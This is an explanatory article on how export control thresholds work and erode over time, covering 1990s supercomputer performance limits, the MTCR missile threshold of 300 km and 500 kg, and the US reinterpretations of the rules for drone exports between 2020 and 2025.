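# Export control thresholds and how technological progress erodes them

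## What an export control threshold is

An export control is a law or regulation that restricts sending goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. Many of these controls depend on a numerical threshold. The missile rules that a group of governments announced in 1987 are strictest for rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. From February 1994, the United States classed every computer rated at 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more as a supercomputer and put extra conditions on its sale abroad. American rules on AI chips have used a similar performance threshold since 2022.

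An export control threshold is the value of a technical parameter at which a stricter rule begins to apply. The parameter is a measurable property, such as range, payload or operations per second. Most problems with thresholds arise because officials set the value at a particular time, with particular products in mind, and the technology then keeps improving.

### Licenses and control lists

Governments usually control exports by requiring a license, which is official permission for a sale, rather than by banning them outright. They publish a control list of the items that need a license, with the parameters that define them. The difficult entries are mostly dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a computer that both an oil company and a missile designer may want.

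In the United States, the President can require export licenses and can remove or revise the requirements as the country's concerns change, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Commerce Department administers the dual-use list. Its licensing office, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, was called the Bureau of Export Administration in the 1990s.

In the early 1990s, American exporters used two main kinds of license. A general license let a company ship without applying if its product and destination met the license's terms. The government issued validated licenses individually, after reviewing an application. According to the Federal Register (1995), the regulations prohibited any export not covered by one of these licenses or some other authorization. Officials were then proposing to reverse this default, so that an export would need a license only if a rule expressly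 required one.

Once an application arrives, the outcome depends on the licensing policy. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can make an exceptional case. The policy usually varies with the destination. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of American controls on high-performance computers, describes the five tiers into which the United States sorted supercomputer buyers by 1992. Sales between the United States and Japan, the two supplier countries, were free of controls. Major allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements. Buyers in the third tier, which included South Korea and Sweden, needed a security plan, and those in the fourth also needed a certificate from the importing government. For countries such as Iran,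 every safeguard applied, and officials would generally refuse the license anyway.

An end-use control is a license requirement that depends on an item's intended use or user as well as its technical properties. Under the American computer rules in the Federal Register (1998), a computer slow enough to go to a given country without an individual license still needed one if the exporter knew that the buyer was a military user or was working on weapons of mass destruction. Such a control covers exports that a threshold alone would allow, but it depends on what the exporter knows, and buyers can lie.

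### The bodies that write the lists

A control by one country achieves little if another country sells the same product, so governments agree on common lists. Three bodies have drawn up most of these lists for missiles, computers and electronics.

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, coordinated Western export controls against the Eastern bloc from 1949 until March 31, 1994. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. It had no treaty or charter. A secretariat of about 30 people worked from an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Any member could veto a change to the control lists.

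The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), created in 1987, covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Category I of its control list contains complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, the facilities that produce them, and their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance. Category II contains everything else on the list, much of it equipment and material with uses outside missiles. According to the MTCR, members consider every transfer case by case but apply the greatest restraint to Category I.

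The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom. Its founders agreed to create it in December 1995 and adopted its basic document in July 1996. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and its 42 member states make decisions by consensus.

The commitments are political, and none of these bodies has ever had the power to punish anyone. NTI describes Wassenaar as a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance, and each government keeps discretion over whether to follow the consensus. Enforcement comes from national law, so an agreed threshold binds a company only once the company's own government has enacted it. After the Wassenaar meeting of December 2017, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the agreed changes into the American control list, revising 50 entries.

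### Why officials use a number

Governments fear that a buyer will gain a dangerous capability, such as being able to put a nuclear warhead on a distant city or simulate a new warhead design on a computer. Customs officers can't detect such a capability by inspecting a shipment, because it depends on the buyer's intentions, staff, data and other equipment, some of which may not exist yet at the time of sale. The product's specifications do exist by then, so regulators choose a measurable property that they believe goes along with the capability and regulate it as a proxy.

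Goodman and colleagues write that the proxy for computers rested on two assumptions, that raw computing performance matters most for weapons work and that a single figure can measure it well enough. The figure used at the time was composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated it from a machine's hardware alone, mainly from how fast its processors ran and how many bits they handled at once. Its designers wanted a simple measure that would apply to many kinds of machine and not depend on software.

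This simplicity is valuable, as the computer industry learned by first doing without it. From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name, and Washington published no accompanying regulations. Manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary, and American ones suspected that their Japanese rivals were treated more leniently. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a common numerical definition. With a published number, a company can work out the legal status of a product before building it, and two equally fast machines from rival makers get the same treatment.

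Checking a product against a threshold also takes little work, and an official can do much of it at a desk. Under current American rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a company that wants to send a computer to a country in one of the more restricted groups enters the machine's performance figure on the application form and attaches technical specifications and product brochures to support it.

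The drawback is that the number may not correspond to the capability it is meant to restrict. Nuclear weapons, the traditional reason for controlling computers, are an example. Goodman and colleagues concluded that designing a basic weapon had never taken enormous computing power, since the designers of the first ones had only mechanical calculators. More advanced designs required a machine of at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from live tests. Without those data, no computer then available was likely to be enough. A limit on computers could therefore slow a country that already had test data, but it did much less to slow one starting from nothing.

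A threshold also works poorly when many machines on the market have similar ratings. Two machines whose ratings differed by tens of percent might do equally useful work if the slower one had better software. The Stanford study argued that wherever officials put the threshold among the common multiprocessor machines of 1995, someone could easily upgrade a machine from below it to above it. Finally, publishing the threshold helps buyers and manufacturers by showing them exactly how much performance the rule allows.

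### Two computers in 1994

Silicon Graphics, a California manufacturer, sold computers rated above and below the 1,500 MTOPS threshold. In the configurations that Goodman and colleagues list, its PowerChallenge was rated at 1,153 MTOPS and its PowerOnyx at 2,124. American engineers used both to simulate how a missile separates from an F/A-18 fighter when the pilot releases it.

The supercomputer threshold was the highest of several. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule that took effect on February 24 of that year, allowed exports of computers of up to 260 MTOPS to most of the world under a general license. Another general license covered computers of up to 1,000 MTOPS, or 500 for countries on a nuclear proliferation list, but excluded China. The PowerChallenge, at 1,153 MTOPS, exceeded both limits, so its exporter had to apply for a validated license for many destinations.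 The exporter could still use another general license for shipments to countries that cooperated in the controls.

That last route was also unavailable for the PowerOnyx unless the buyer was in Japan. At 2,124 MTOPS, it was legally a supercomputer, and the bureau applied foreign-policy controls to supercomputers bound for any other country. Depending on the buyer's tier, the exporter could also face security safeguards, such as 24-hour surveillance of the computer, software to audit its activity records, or limits on who could get near it. In later versions of these safeguard plans, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out for exporters, the buyer certified that it would not use the computer for any of a list of unauthorized activities.

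There was no engineering reason to draw the line at 1,500. American negotiators had wanted 2,000 but settled with Japan on 1,500, and the Bureau of Export Administration announced in the same rule that it was still seeking the higher figure. A single-processor Cray C90, a supercomputer in the everyday sense, rated 1,437 and so fell outside the legal definition.

A machine's rating could also rise after the sale. Silicon Graphics sold the PowerChallenge with 2 to 18 processors, at March 1994 prices of $128,000 to $1.2 million. On most machines of this type, a user could switch off the power, insert more processor boards and restart without the manufacturer knowing. The bureau withheld one of its general licenses from parts that would raise a computer to the supercomputer level, but this restriction, too, applied only if the exporter knew they would do so.

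### How a threshold erodes

Erosion is the loss of a threshold's power to separate what officials meant to restrict from what they meant to leave free. It takes six forms:

- Ordinary products improve until they cross the line, as workstations did in the early 1990s, when their makers began to find themselves classed as supercomputer companies.
- The item becomes available elsewhere, as when India, frustrated by the cost of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them, introduced one of its own in 1992.
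- Buyers combine many permitted items into something more powerful, for instance by linking workstations through an ordinary network with free software.
- Manufacturers design products to score just beneath the line while keeping as much useful performance as they can.
- The measure stops tracking the capability, a risk with any rating in MTOPS, which, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) cautions, indicates raw speed and not how a machine will perform on a given task.
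- Officials change what the number applies to, as the Bureau of Export Administration did in 1994 when it revised the formula for calculating MTOPS and warned that some computers might gain or lose supercomputer status as a result.

The forms overlap. India's Param 8600 was a foreign alternative to a Cray, built by combining commercial microprocessors from Western companies. Better software erodes a threshold without any change in the hardware. Goodman and colleagues observe that as algorithms improve, the computing power a given military task requires tends to fall, so a machine that was too slow one year may be fast enough a few years later. Changing what the number applies to requires no new technology, and it can tighten a control as well as loosen it.

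Raising a threshold is often the remedy for its erosion. A government that raises it above the performance of ordinary machines gives up control over computers it could no longer keep from anyone, and the threshold again separates those computers from ones it can control. The remedy is delayed by the revision lag, the time between a change in technology and the corresponding change in the rule. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, feared that progress could make parts of the regulations obsolete before the government had published them. The 1,500 MTOPS threshold stayed useful somewhat longer than that. It took effect in February 1994, and by mid-1995 the Stanford study judged that no government could effectively control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

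## The 300 km and 500 kg missile threshold

The seven governments that founded the MTCR announced its Category I threshold of 500 kg and 300 km in April 1987, and neither number has changed since. By contrast, the American computer threshold of 1994 lost much of its effect within two years. The missile threshold has lasted longer partly because its negotiators based the payload figure on the weight of a country's first nuclear warhead, which changes far more slowly than the speed of a workstation.

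### Where the numbers came from

The first American definition of a controlled missile contained no numbers. Around 1980, several developing countries were testing large rockets or trying to buy parts for them. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists South Korea's ballistic missile test in 1978, Iraq's attempt the next year to buy retired rocket stages from Italy, and India's launch of its SLV-3 space rocket in July 1980. President Reagan responded on November 30, 1982, with a classified order, *National Security Decision Directive Number 70* (1982). It covered any unmanned vehicle that someone could reasonably modify to carry a nuclear warhead "a significant distance", meaning beyond the immediate battlefield. A manufacturer could not have used this definition to determine which of its rockets needed a license.

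The directive also instructed officials to seek the cooperation of other supplier countries. According to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, formal talks began in 1983 among the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, and Canada and Japan joined later. The seven countries reached an interim agreement in 1985, which set a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range as the threshold for a nuclear-capable missile.

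Space rockets were the most difficult issue in the negotiations. The technology in a satellite launcher is almost identical to that in a ballistic missile, so the Americans wanted the same controls on both. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), they needed some 18 months to persuade the other six governments, because the controls could damage those governments' joint space projects and relations with developing countries. The seven governments announced the regime on April 16, 1987.

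Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who helped negotiate the rules, explained that the 500 kg payload threshold is the mass of "a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon" (quoted in Spector (2018), *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, traces the figure to a consensus among intelligence analysts that a first-generation weapon would weigh at least that much. The threshold was therefore based on an estimate of what a beginner could build, while experienced nuclear powers were already making much lighter warheads.

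The origin of the 300 km figure is less clear. Speier described it as the strategic distance in the most compact regions where anyone seemed likely to use nuclear weapons, and Bowen adds that this mainly meant the Middle East. Wolfsthal, however, writes that the negotiators modeled the figures on the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. Ozga cites a Canadian government statement that 300 km was a convenient and achievable figure to build controls around. Geography explains why the limit had to be a few hundred kilometers, but the Scud and the appeal of a round number probably had more to do with the choice of 300 over 250 or 350.

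The negotiators left out manned aircraft, although many fighter-bombers can carry more than 500 kg much farther than 300 km. At the 1987 press conference, a Reagan administration official said there was no feasible way to put comparable controls on the aircraft market, which was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

### What each category triggers

Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" to Category I exports, whatever the buyer's purpose. They may approve one only on rare occasions, and only if the buyer's government gives binding undertakings about how it will use the item and the supplier's government takes responsibility for ensuring compliance. Until further notice, members do not authorize any exports of factories for making Category I systems.

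A system that contains a Category I item, such as a large rocket stage, also counts as Category I unless the item cannot be separated, removed or copied.

Members have more freedom to approve Category II exports, which include gyroscopes, propellant chemicals, high-strength steels and test stands for large rocket engines. If an item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the supplier first needs assurances from the buyer's government that it will not change the item's use, copy it or pass it on without consent. A missile just below the Category I threshold can therefore still need a license, but its seller does not face a presumption of refusal.

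### How members measure range and payload

A missile flies farther with a light warhead than with a heavy one, so its maker can advertise whichever combination of range and warhead weight suits the sale. The definitions in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) are meant to prevent this.

Range is "the maximum distance" that the system "is capable of travelling in the mode of stable flight", measured along the surface of the Earth. Officials assume full tanks, a standard atmosphere and no wind. For a rocket, they use the trajectory that takes it farthest. For a drone, they use the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude and count the distance one way, even if the operator would normally need it to return. They ignore operational restrictions and the limits of data links, so a drone that loses contact with its controller at 200 km may still have a range of 2,000 km.

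Payload is "the total mass that can be carried or delivered", excluding mass the vehicle uses to stay in flight. It covers more than explosives. On a ballistic missile with a separating warhead section, the payload includes the whole re-entry vehicle with its guidance, fuzes and any decoys.

The annex also instructs governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload when they review an export. A missile advertised as carrying 800 kg for 280 km belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*, members clarified this point in 1993. Vann Van Diepen led American work on the regime from 1991 to 2006. In a foreword to *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, Speier's (1995) account of the talks, he writes that people still routinely misunderstand some of the regime's texts.

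### Iraq's lengthened Scud

The Scud-B shows why the trade-off between range and payload matters. Its published range is between 280 and 300 km with a warhead of about 1,000 kg. At the lower figure, a literal reading of the threshold would put the missile the negotiators had in mind outside Category I.

During its war with Iran, Iraq wanted to hit Tehran, which was beyond the Scud's range, so its engineers built a longer version, the Al-Husayn. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*, they cut the tanks in half and welded in extra sections, 85 cm for the oxidizer and 45 cm for the fuel, which made room for another 1,040 kg of propellant. They seem to have taken the sections from other Scuds, using three missiles to make two. They also cut the warhead from about 1,000 kg to less than 500 kg, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Historical Background*.

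The rocket equation gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. A rocket's ideal final speed is v = u × ln(M/m), where u is the exhaust speed, M is the mass at launch, and m is the mass after the propellant has burned. Over a few hundred kilometers, range is roughly proportional to the square of that speed. The table applies both relationships to the weights in the Nautilus Institute's *Missiles Table 3* and the Wisconsin Project's propellant figures, starting from the ordinary Scud's range of 300 km.

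| Missile | Launch weight | Propellant | Payload | Published range | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B | 5,900 kg | about 4,000 kg | 985 kg | 300 km | starting point |
| Scud-B with lighter warhead | 5,415 kg | about 4,000 kg | 500 kg | – | about 420 km |
| Al-Husayn | 6,400 kg | about 5,040 kg | 500 kg | 600 km | about 560 km |

The calculation leaves out air resistance and gravity while the engine burns, so the results are approximate. Still, a lighter warhead would take an otherwise unmodified Scud well past 300 km. But the Defense Department reports that Iraq's modifications made the missile unstable in flight, partly because they moved its center of gravity.

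Published estimates of the Al-Husayn's payload vary widely. The Nautilus Institute gives 500 kg, FAS's *Al Hussein / al-Husayn* gives 300 to 350 kg, and the Washington Institute's *Assessing Iraq's Al-Husayn Missiles* gives no more than about 190 kg. The missile belongs in Category I on all three estimates. Although 190 kg is below the 500 kg threshold, by the same arithmetic a missile of this size that flew 600 km with that payload could carry 500 kg between 450 and 500 km.

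### The changes of 1992 and 1993

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several kinds of missile. Such warheads can weigh much less than 500 kg, so a missile too small for a crude nuclear weapon could still deliver them. According to Spector, the members made three changes in response.

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime widened its purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction. They extended the presumption of denial to any missile of any size, listed or not, if the supplier's government judged that the buyer intended it for such weapons. They also added Item 19 to Category II to cover complete rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more, regardless of payload.

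The Washington Institute reports an analyst's 1999 estimate that an improved version of another Iraqi missile, the Al-Samoud, might carry 300 kg for 230 km or 200 kg for 300 km. Such a missile is too small for Category I, but a 300 km range with the lighter payload would bring it under Item 19. Members have since extended the annex to drones of any range that can either fly themselves or travel out of the operator's sight, and that have equipment for spraying more than 20 liters of aerosol.

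The rule on intended use is harder to apply because intelligence agencies have to assess a buyer's intentions, whereas range and payload can be estimated from a missile's design. Ozga writes that the 1993 changes tightened the controls substantially "in theory". She also points out that regime members regularly sold smaller missile systems to outsiders, which made further tightening difficult.

### Missiles built to the limit

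China developed the M-11 mainly for export in the 1980s. Wolfsthal gives its reported range as 280 km with an 800 kg payload. China, which was not a member, argued that the rules did not cover the missile because its range was under 300 km. The United States answered that the M-11 would fly more than 300 km if its payload were cut to 500 kg.

The argument lasted years because American law linked sanctions to it. The United States imposed sanctions in June 1991 over missile transfers to Pakistan and lifted them the next year, after China promised in writing to observe the guidelines. It imposed them again in August 1993 over M-11 components. On October 4, 1994, the two governments agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capabilities", and the United States promised to lift the sanctions. The agreement reflected the American position in general terms, but Chinese officials never said publicly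 that it applied to the M-11. CSIS's *DF-11* gives a range of 500 to 600 km for the DF-11A, a later Chinese version.

The M-11 was below only one of the two thresholds. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of a more recent ballistic missile, at 280 km and 480 kg, which is below both. Reducing its payload would extend its range, perhaps beyond 300 km and into Item 19, but could not bring it into Category I, because the payload would be even further below 500 kg. The Russian army's own Iskander-M reportedly flies up to about 500 km. Because the annex disregards operational restrictions such as software limits, an export model of that missile would have to be physically less capable to stay out of Category I.

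BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had an advertised range of 290 km and a warhead of 200 to 300 kg. At that weight, the relevant threshold was Item 19's 300 km range rather than Category I. Russia was already a member of the regime, but India did not join until June 27, 2016. Spector notes that the members did not require India to give up its Category I missiles. In March 2017, India tested a BrahMos with a range of about 450 km. An increase of more than half within nine months of joining suggests that the original figure reflected the export rules more than the limits of the engine.

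### South Korea's separate limits

The MTCR restricts what its members export but not what they build for themselves. The United States, however, used similar numbers to limit the missiles of its ally South Korea. In 1979, the year after its first ballistic missile test, South Korea agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km. A new agreement in 2001 raised the limit to the MTCR's figures of 300 km and 500 kg.

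In October 2012 the United States and South Korea agreed on a range limit of 800 km, according to NTI. The 500 kg payload limit still applied at that range, but South Korea could build shorter-range missiles with heavier warheads. The two governments dropped the payload limit in 2017 and ended the remaining restrictions in May 2021. Changes in North Korea's arsenal had altered Washington's view of what its ally needed, but no advance in rocketry had made the 300 km threshold obsolete. South Korea remained in the MTCR throughout, under the same export threshold as the other members.

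### Why the threshold has lasted

Members often revise the annex, but they mostly change details. The only agreed change in the March 14, 2024 edition concerned maraging steel, a strong alloy. The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which explains the latest update to the EU's own control list, still refers to that edition.

Physical constraints best explain why the threshold has survived. A country's first nuclear warhead is heavy because its designers lack the test data and experience to make it smaller, and progress elsewhere helps them only a little. Carrying 500 kg over 300 km still takes a large rocket, as it did in 1987, and the distances between cities in a given region have not changed. Ordinary commercial products also don't reach the threshold as they improve, because hardly anyone outside the armed forces and the space industry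 has a use for a rocket of this size. Computer makers, by contrast, passed the computer threshold of 1,500 million operations per second in the normal course of business.

The threshold has also been useful. Argentina ended its Condor II missile project in 1990 under an embargo and diplomatic pressure from MTCR members, and Spector credits diplomacy based on MTCR standards with helping to stop or limit programs in Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan. He adds that changes of government and the end of the Cold War helped in nearly all these cases. The regime did much less to stop suppliers outside it. North Korea kept selling Scuds to Iran and Syria despite U.S. sanctions.

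The threshold's long survival is weak evidence that its numbers are right, because any one of the regime's 35 current members, including Russia, can block a change. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* warns that a state can hold up revisions for political reasons. The physical explanation for the threshold therefore has to be checked against the technology.

The 500 kg payload threshold still matches warhead weights fairly well. FAS estimates that a plutonium warhead Pakistan could probably deploy would weigh around 500 kg, almost exactly what the negotiators expected from a new nuclear state. But the W80, which the United States was fitting to cruise missiles in the 1980s, weighs about 130 kg. The threshold would therefore be a poor guide to what an experienced nuclear power, or a newer one that had learned to make smaller weapons, could deliver. Item 19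 covers some missiles with payloads below 500 kg, but with a weaker presumption against the sale.

Precise conventional missiles are a bigger problem for the threshold, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. Half of all Scud-Bs would land more than about 800 meters from their target, according to the Nautilus Institute's table. At that accuracy, half a ton of ordinary explosive is unlikely to destroy a particular building, so a buyer might well have had a nuclear or chemical warhead in mind. A modern missile that lands within some tens of meters of its target can destroy an airfield's fuel store or a command post with a conventional warhead. The Iskander-E, which is just below the threshold, can do this. The regime's purpose is to limit weapons of mass destruction, so this isn't a failure by its own standard, but a missile below 300 km and 500 kg is now a much more serious weapon than it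 was in 1987.

The threshold works worst for drones. Russia has launched thousands of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine, each with a warhead of around 50 kg and a range of well over 1,000 km. Their payload is about a tenth of the threshold, so they fall into Category II despite their range. A large, slow surveillance drone, by contrast, can fall into Category I because it carries heavy cameras and a lot of fuel. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argued in the New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the 1980s benchmark had become badly outdated as drones advanced. He was defending a July 2020 decision under which, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States began treating some Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II.

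## Drones and the changed reading of the missile rules

Between 2020 and 2025, the United States largely stopped treating big military drones as missiles when deciding who could buy them. The MTCR's members did not change the threshold of 300 km and 500 kg in those years, and the drones still exceed it, but American officials changed the consequences of exceeding it.

### Why a drone counted as a missile

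The negotiators had nuclear missiles in mind, but Category I covers unmanned vehicles of any kind. Its text lists reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles.

General Atomics' MQ-9 Reaper carries well over 500 kg of sensors and weapons and can stay in the air for more than 30 hours, according to ABC News' *US gives initial approval for Qatar to purchase MQ-9 armed drones*. At only 200 km/h, it would fly 6,000 km in 30 hours, 20 times the 300 km threshold. Unlike a missile, it can then land and fly again. So can an F-16 fighter, which carries a heavier load and flies far faster, but the negotiators had left manned aircraft out of the rules, so only the Reaper faced a presumption of denial.

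American sales of Category I drones were therefore few. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) names four buyers, all members of the regime: Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Kimball's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (2020) reports that Washington turned down Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey, a member since 1997, could export its Bayraktar TB2 much more freely because it is too light for Category I.

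### The proposal to the other members

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. It circulated a white paper at the regime's 2017 plenary and formally proposed in March 2018 that members treat a Category I drone as Category II if its maximum speed was below 800 km/h and it was not a cruise missile. The proposal also defined "cruise missile" and specified how to determine a drone's speed, neither of which the annex did. Christopher Ford, the State Department official who led the effort, explained in his paper on the New Paradigms Forum that the speed would come from existing airworthiness standards, so that exporters and licensing officers could look it up.

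Over the next two years the members discussed the idea at five technical meetings, two plenaries and other meetings. As concessions, the Americans lowered the speed to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the slowest known cruise missiles, and excluded drones specially designed for stealth.

According to Ford, many members supported the revised version, but some held out, which was enough to block it. He didn't name them, but his example of a country that might block it was "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", which sounds like Russia. Ford was a frustrated negotiator, and his account gives little idea of what the holdouts objected to.

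### The 800 km/h criterion

On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration announced that it would apply the proposal on its own, returning to the 800 km/h figure. Ford explained that the national policy excluded cruise missiles by name, so it did not need the extra margin. The higher figure still covered most surveillance drones and left out most advanced combat drones. Kimball lists the Predator, the Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk among the aircraft that benefited.

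The decision told American officials how to use the discretion that the MTCR's guidelines leave to each government, and it left the guidelines and annex unchanged. It applied to both military and dual-use drones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*, and the Commerce Department adjusted its licensing procedures in January 2021. Officials now reviewed applications to export slow Category I drones case by case, without a presumption of denial. They still required assurances about end use, required buyers to get American consent before arming an unarmed drone, and refused exports of production facilities.

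In his legal defense, Ford argued that evidence can overcome a presumption, as when a prosecutor overcomes the presumption of innocence. Members had come to treat the MTCR's presumption as a ban, though the guidelines call each export decision the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government making it. The United States was only the first to say openly when it would consider the presumption overcome.

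This is a reasonable reading of the text, but the courtroom comparison also shows its weakness. A prosecutor has to overcome the presumption of innocence separately for each defendant, whereas the 2020 policy overcame the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft because of their speed. The guidelines allow Category I exports only on "rare occasions". Ford could answer that officials would still examine every sale, but they would do so under the looser Category II standard.

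Practice changed less than the policy suggested. In *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Tom Karako writes that the administration left the detailed guidance to the State Department's nonproliferation offices, and that the new process added its own delays and conditions. President Biden kept the 2020 policy but took a harder line on arms for Saudi Arabia in 2021, citing the war in Yemen, so a buyer that cleared the missile rules could still be refused for other reasons.

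### The two changes of 2025

Biden's own revision focused more on the buyer than on the product. He signed a national security memorandum on January 3, 2025, and the administration published a summary but not the text, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), promises more flexible case-by-case review of "certain" Category I missiles, drones and space rockets for "certain partners with strong export control systems". It rules out the transfer of complete factories that could make a Category I system independently. It also keeps the general policy of not supporting Category I military missile programs outside the regime.

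In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Vann Van Diepen, the former head of American work on the regime, compares the memorandum with the September 1993 policy it replaced. He concludes that the new policy apparently ended a traditional American ban on all Category I exports to non-members. Karako thinks it arguably went further than either of Trump's changes, since it covered missiles as well as drones, but he could not tell whether officials had meaningfully implemented it.

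On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Officials would judge each sale under the Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, the general American policy on arms sales, which covers human rights and regional stability as well as proliferation. Karako takes the change to cover drones of any speed. But the department did not publish technical parameters, and National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) notes that the treatment of loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, was still unclear.

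The legal change was again small. Officials applied a different test when deciding whether to approve military drone exports, but those exports still needed government approval, and the department left the list of controlled munitions as it was.

Dropping the speed criterion mattered most for a new kind of aircraft, jet-powered drones that fly as wingmen to piloted fighters. The New Arab's *Trump to reinterpret 1987 missile treaty to sell heavy attack drones abroad* (2025), a Reuters report, says the administration timed the change to help companies developing them. In 2020, Ford had put advanced combat drones, the category these aircraft belong to, among the higher-risk systems that would remain "effectively non-exportable except on rare occasions".

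### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025, and *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) reported that the September announcement made the sale possible. By November the talks had grown to include as many as 130 MQ-9Bs, a newer version, and 200 jet-powered Gambit combat drones, with some production in Saudi Arabia. The president of General Atomics' aircraft division gave these figures in Breaking Defense's *Saudis could buy up to 200 CCA drones, in addition to MQ-9s* and said the deal was "still in the works". In February 2026, FW MAG's *World Defense Show Kicks Off in Riyadh* still described the Gambit purchase as uncertain.

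The United Arab Emirates had been waiting even longer. Its drone order was at first tied to a stalled purchase of F-35 fighters, and the drone sale still stalled after the two governments separated the deals. General Atomics said in November 2025 that some remaining conditions had just been lifted. Two months later it signed a memorandum with an Emirati company, Calidus, on building MQ-9Bs and Gambits together in the Emirates. The work could include airframe manufacturing and final assembly, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and Calidus Sign MOU To Collaborate on Co-Production of MQ-9B* (2026). If the plan goes ahead, it may test the MTCR's only absolute prohibition, which covers exports of Category I production facilities, although Biden's summary had ruled out only complete factories.

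The September change had little to do with other sales. The State Department approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs to Qatar, for an estimated $1.96 billion, in March 2025, so the earlier policies already allowed a sale to a buyer outside the regime. Germany, which ordered eight in January 2026, is a member and had bought Category I drones before. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* valued signed MQ-9B deals at $12 billion in July 2026, but that figure doesn't separate sales that needed the new policy from those that would have happened without it.

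### Whether a drone is an aircraft

Supporters of the changes argue first that a large drone is an airplane whose pilot sits somewhere else. "They are aircraft", Karako said in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a panel discussion. Ford made the more limited argument that slow drones do not pose the nuclear threat the regime's founders had in mind. This is the strongest part of their case, because a government that wanted to deliver a nuclear weapon by air would do better with a fighter-bomber, which the MTCR has never covered.

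Critics reply that the boundary between a drone and a cruise missile is hard to maintain, because an operator can always choose not to bring a drone back. Some experts have warned for at least 25 years that a buyer could convert drones into cruise missiles or use them to spread chemical or biological agents. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the conversion risk, and that it is unclear whether any country has tried such a conversion.

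Congress has considered using reusability as the dividing line. A June 2026 amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) defines the drones it covers as those "designed to be reusable", and a related House bill would have officials treat such drones as manned aircraft under the Arms Export Control Act. This criterion separates a Reaper from a Shahed or a cruise missile better than the 800 km/h speed threshold does, because a Shahed also flies slower than that. But it depends on what the designer intended, and the MTCR's founders preferred to measure what a vehicle could physically do.

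In a February 2018 speech, Van Diepen warned that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimize relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles, because armies increasingly used those in ordinary operations too. Karako now makes almost exactly that argument. He writes that accurate guidance has turned missiles into normal conventional weapons, and he criticizes the 2025 policy for relaxing the rules only for drones. He would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, and would help countries such as Japan and Australia build long-range missiles themselves. He thinks allies without strong conventional forces may otherwise want nuclear weapons. The MTCR's members have not adopted his proposal.

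### Whether refusal achieves anything

The next argument is foreign availability. Companies from China and Israel, which are not members, have won drone sales in the Middle East. Ford argued that by refusing to sell, members left the market to the suppliers who cared least about proliferation. Karako adds that the refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own drone and missile industries.

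Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute, disputed the commercial half of this argument in 2020. She told reporters that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, which Category I had never restricted. The TB2 supports her point, because Turkey sold it while bound by the same guidelines as the United States, so the drone's success isn't evidence that the guidelines held American companies back. The commercial argument is stronger for the heaviest drones. According to press and expert reports, China has exported Category I drones, although it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

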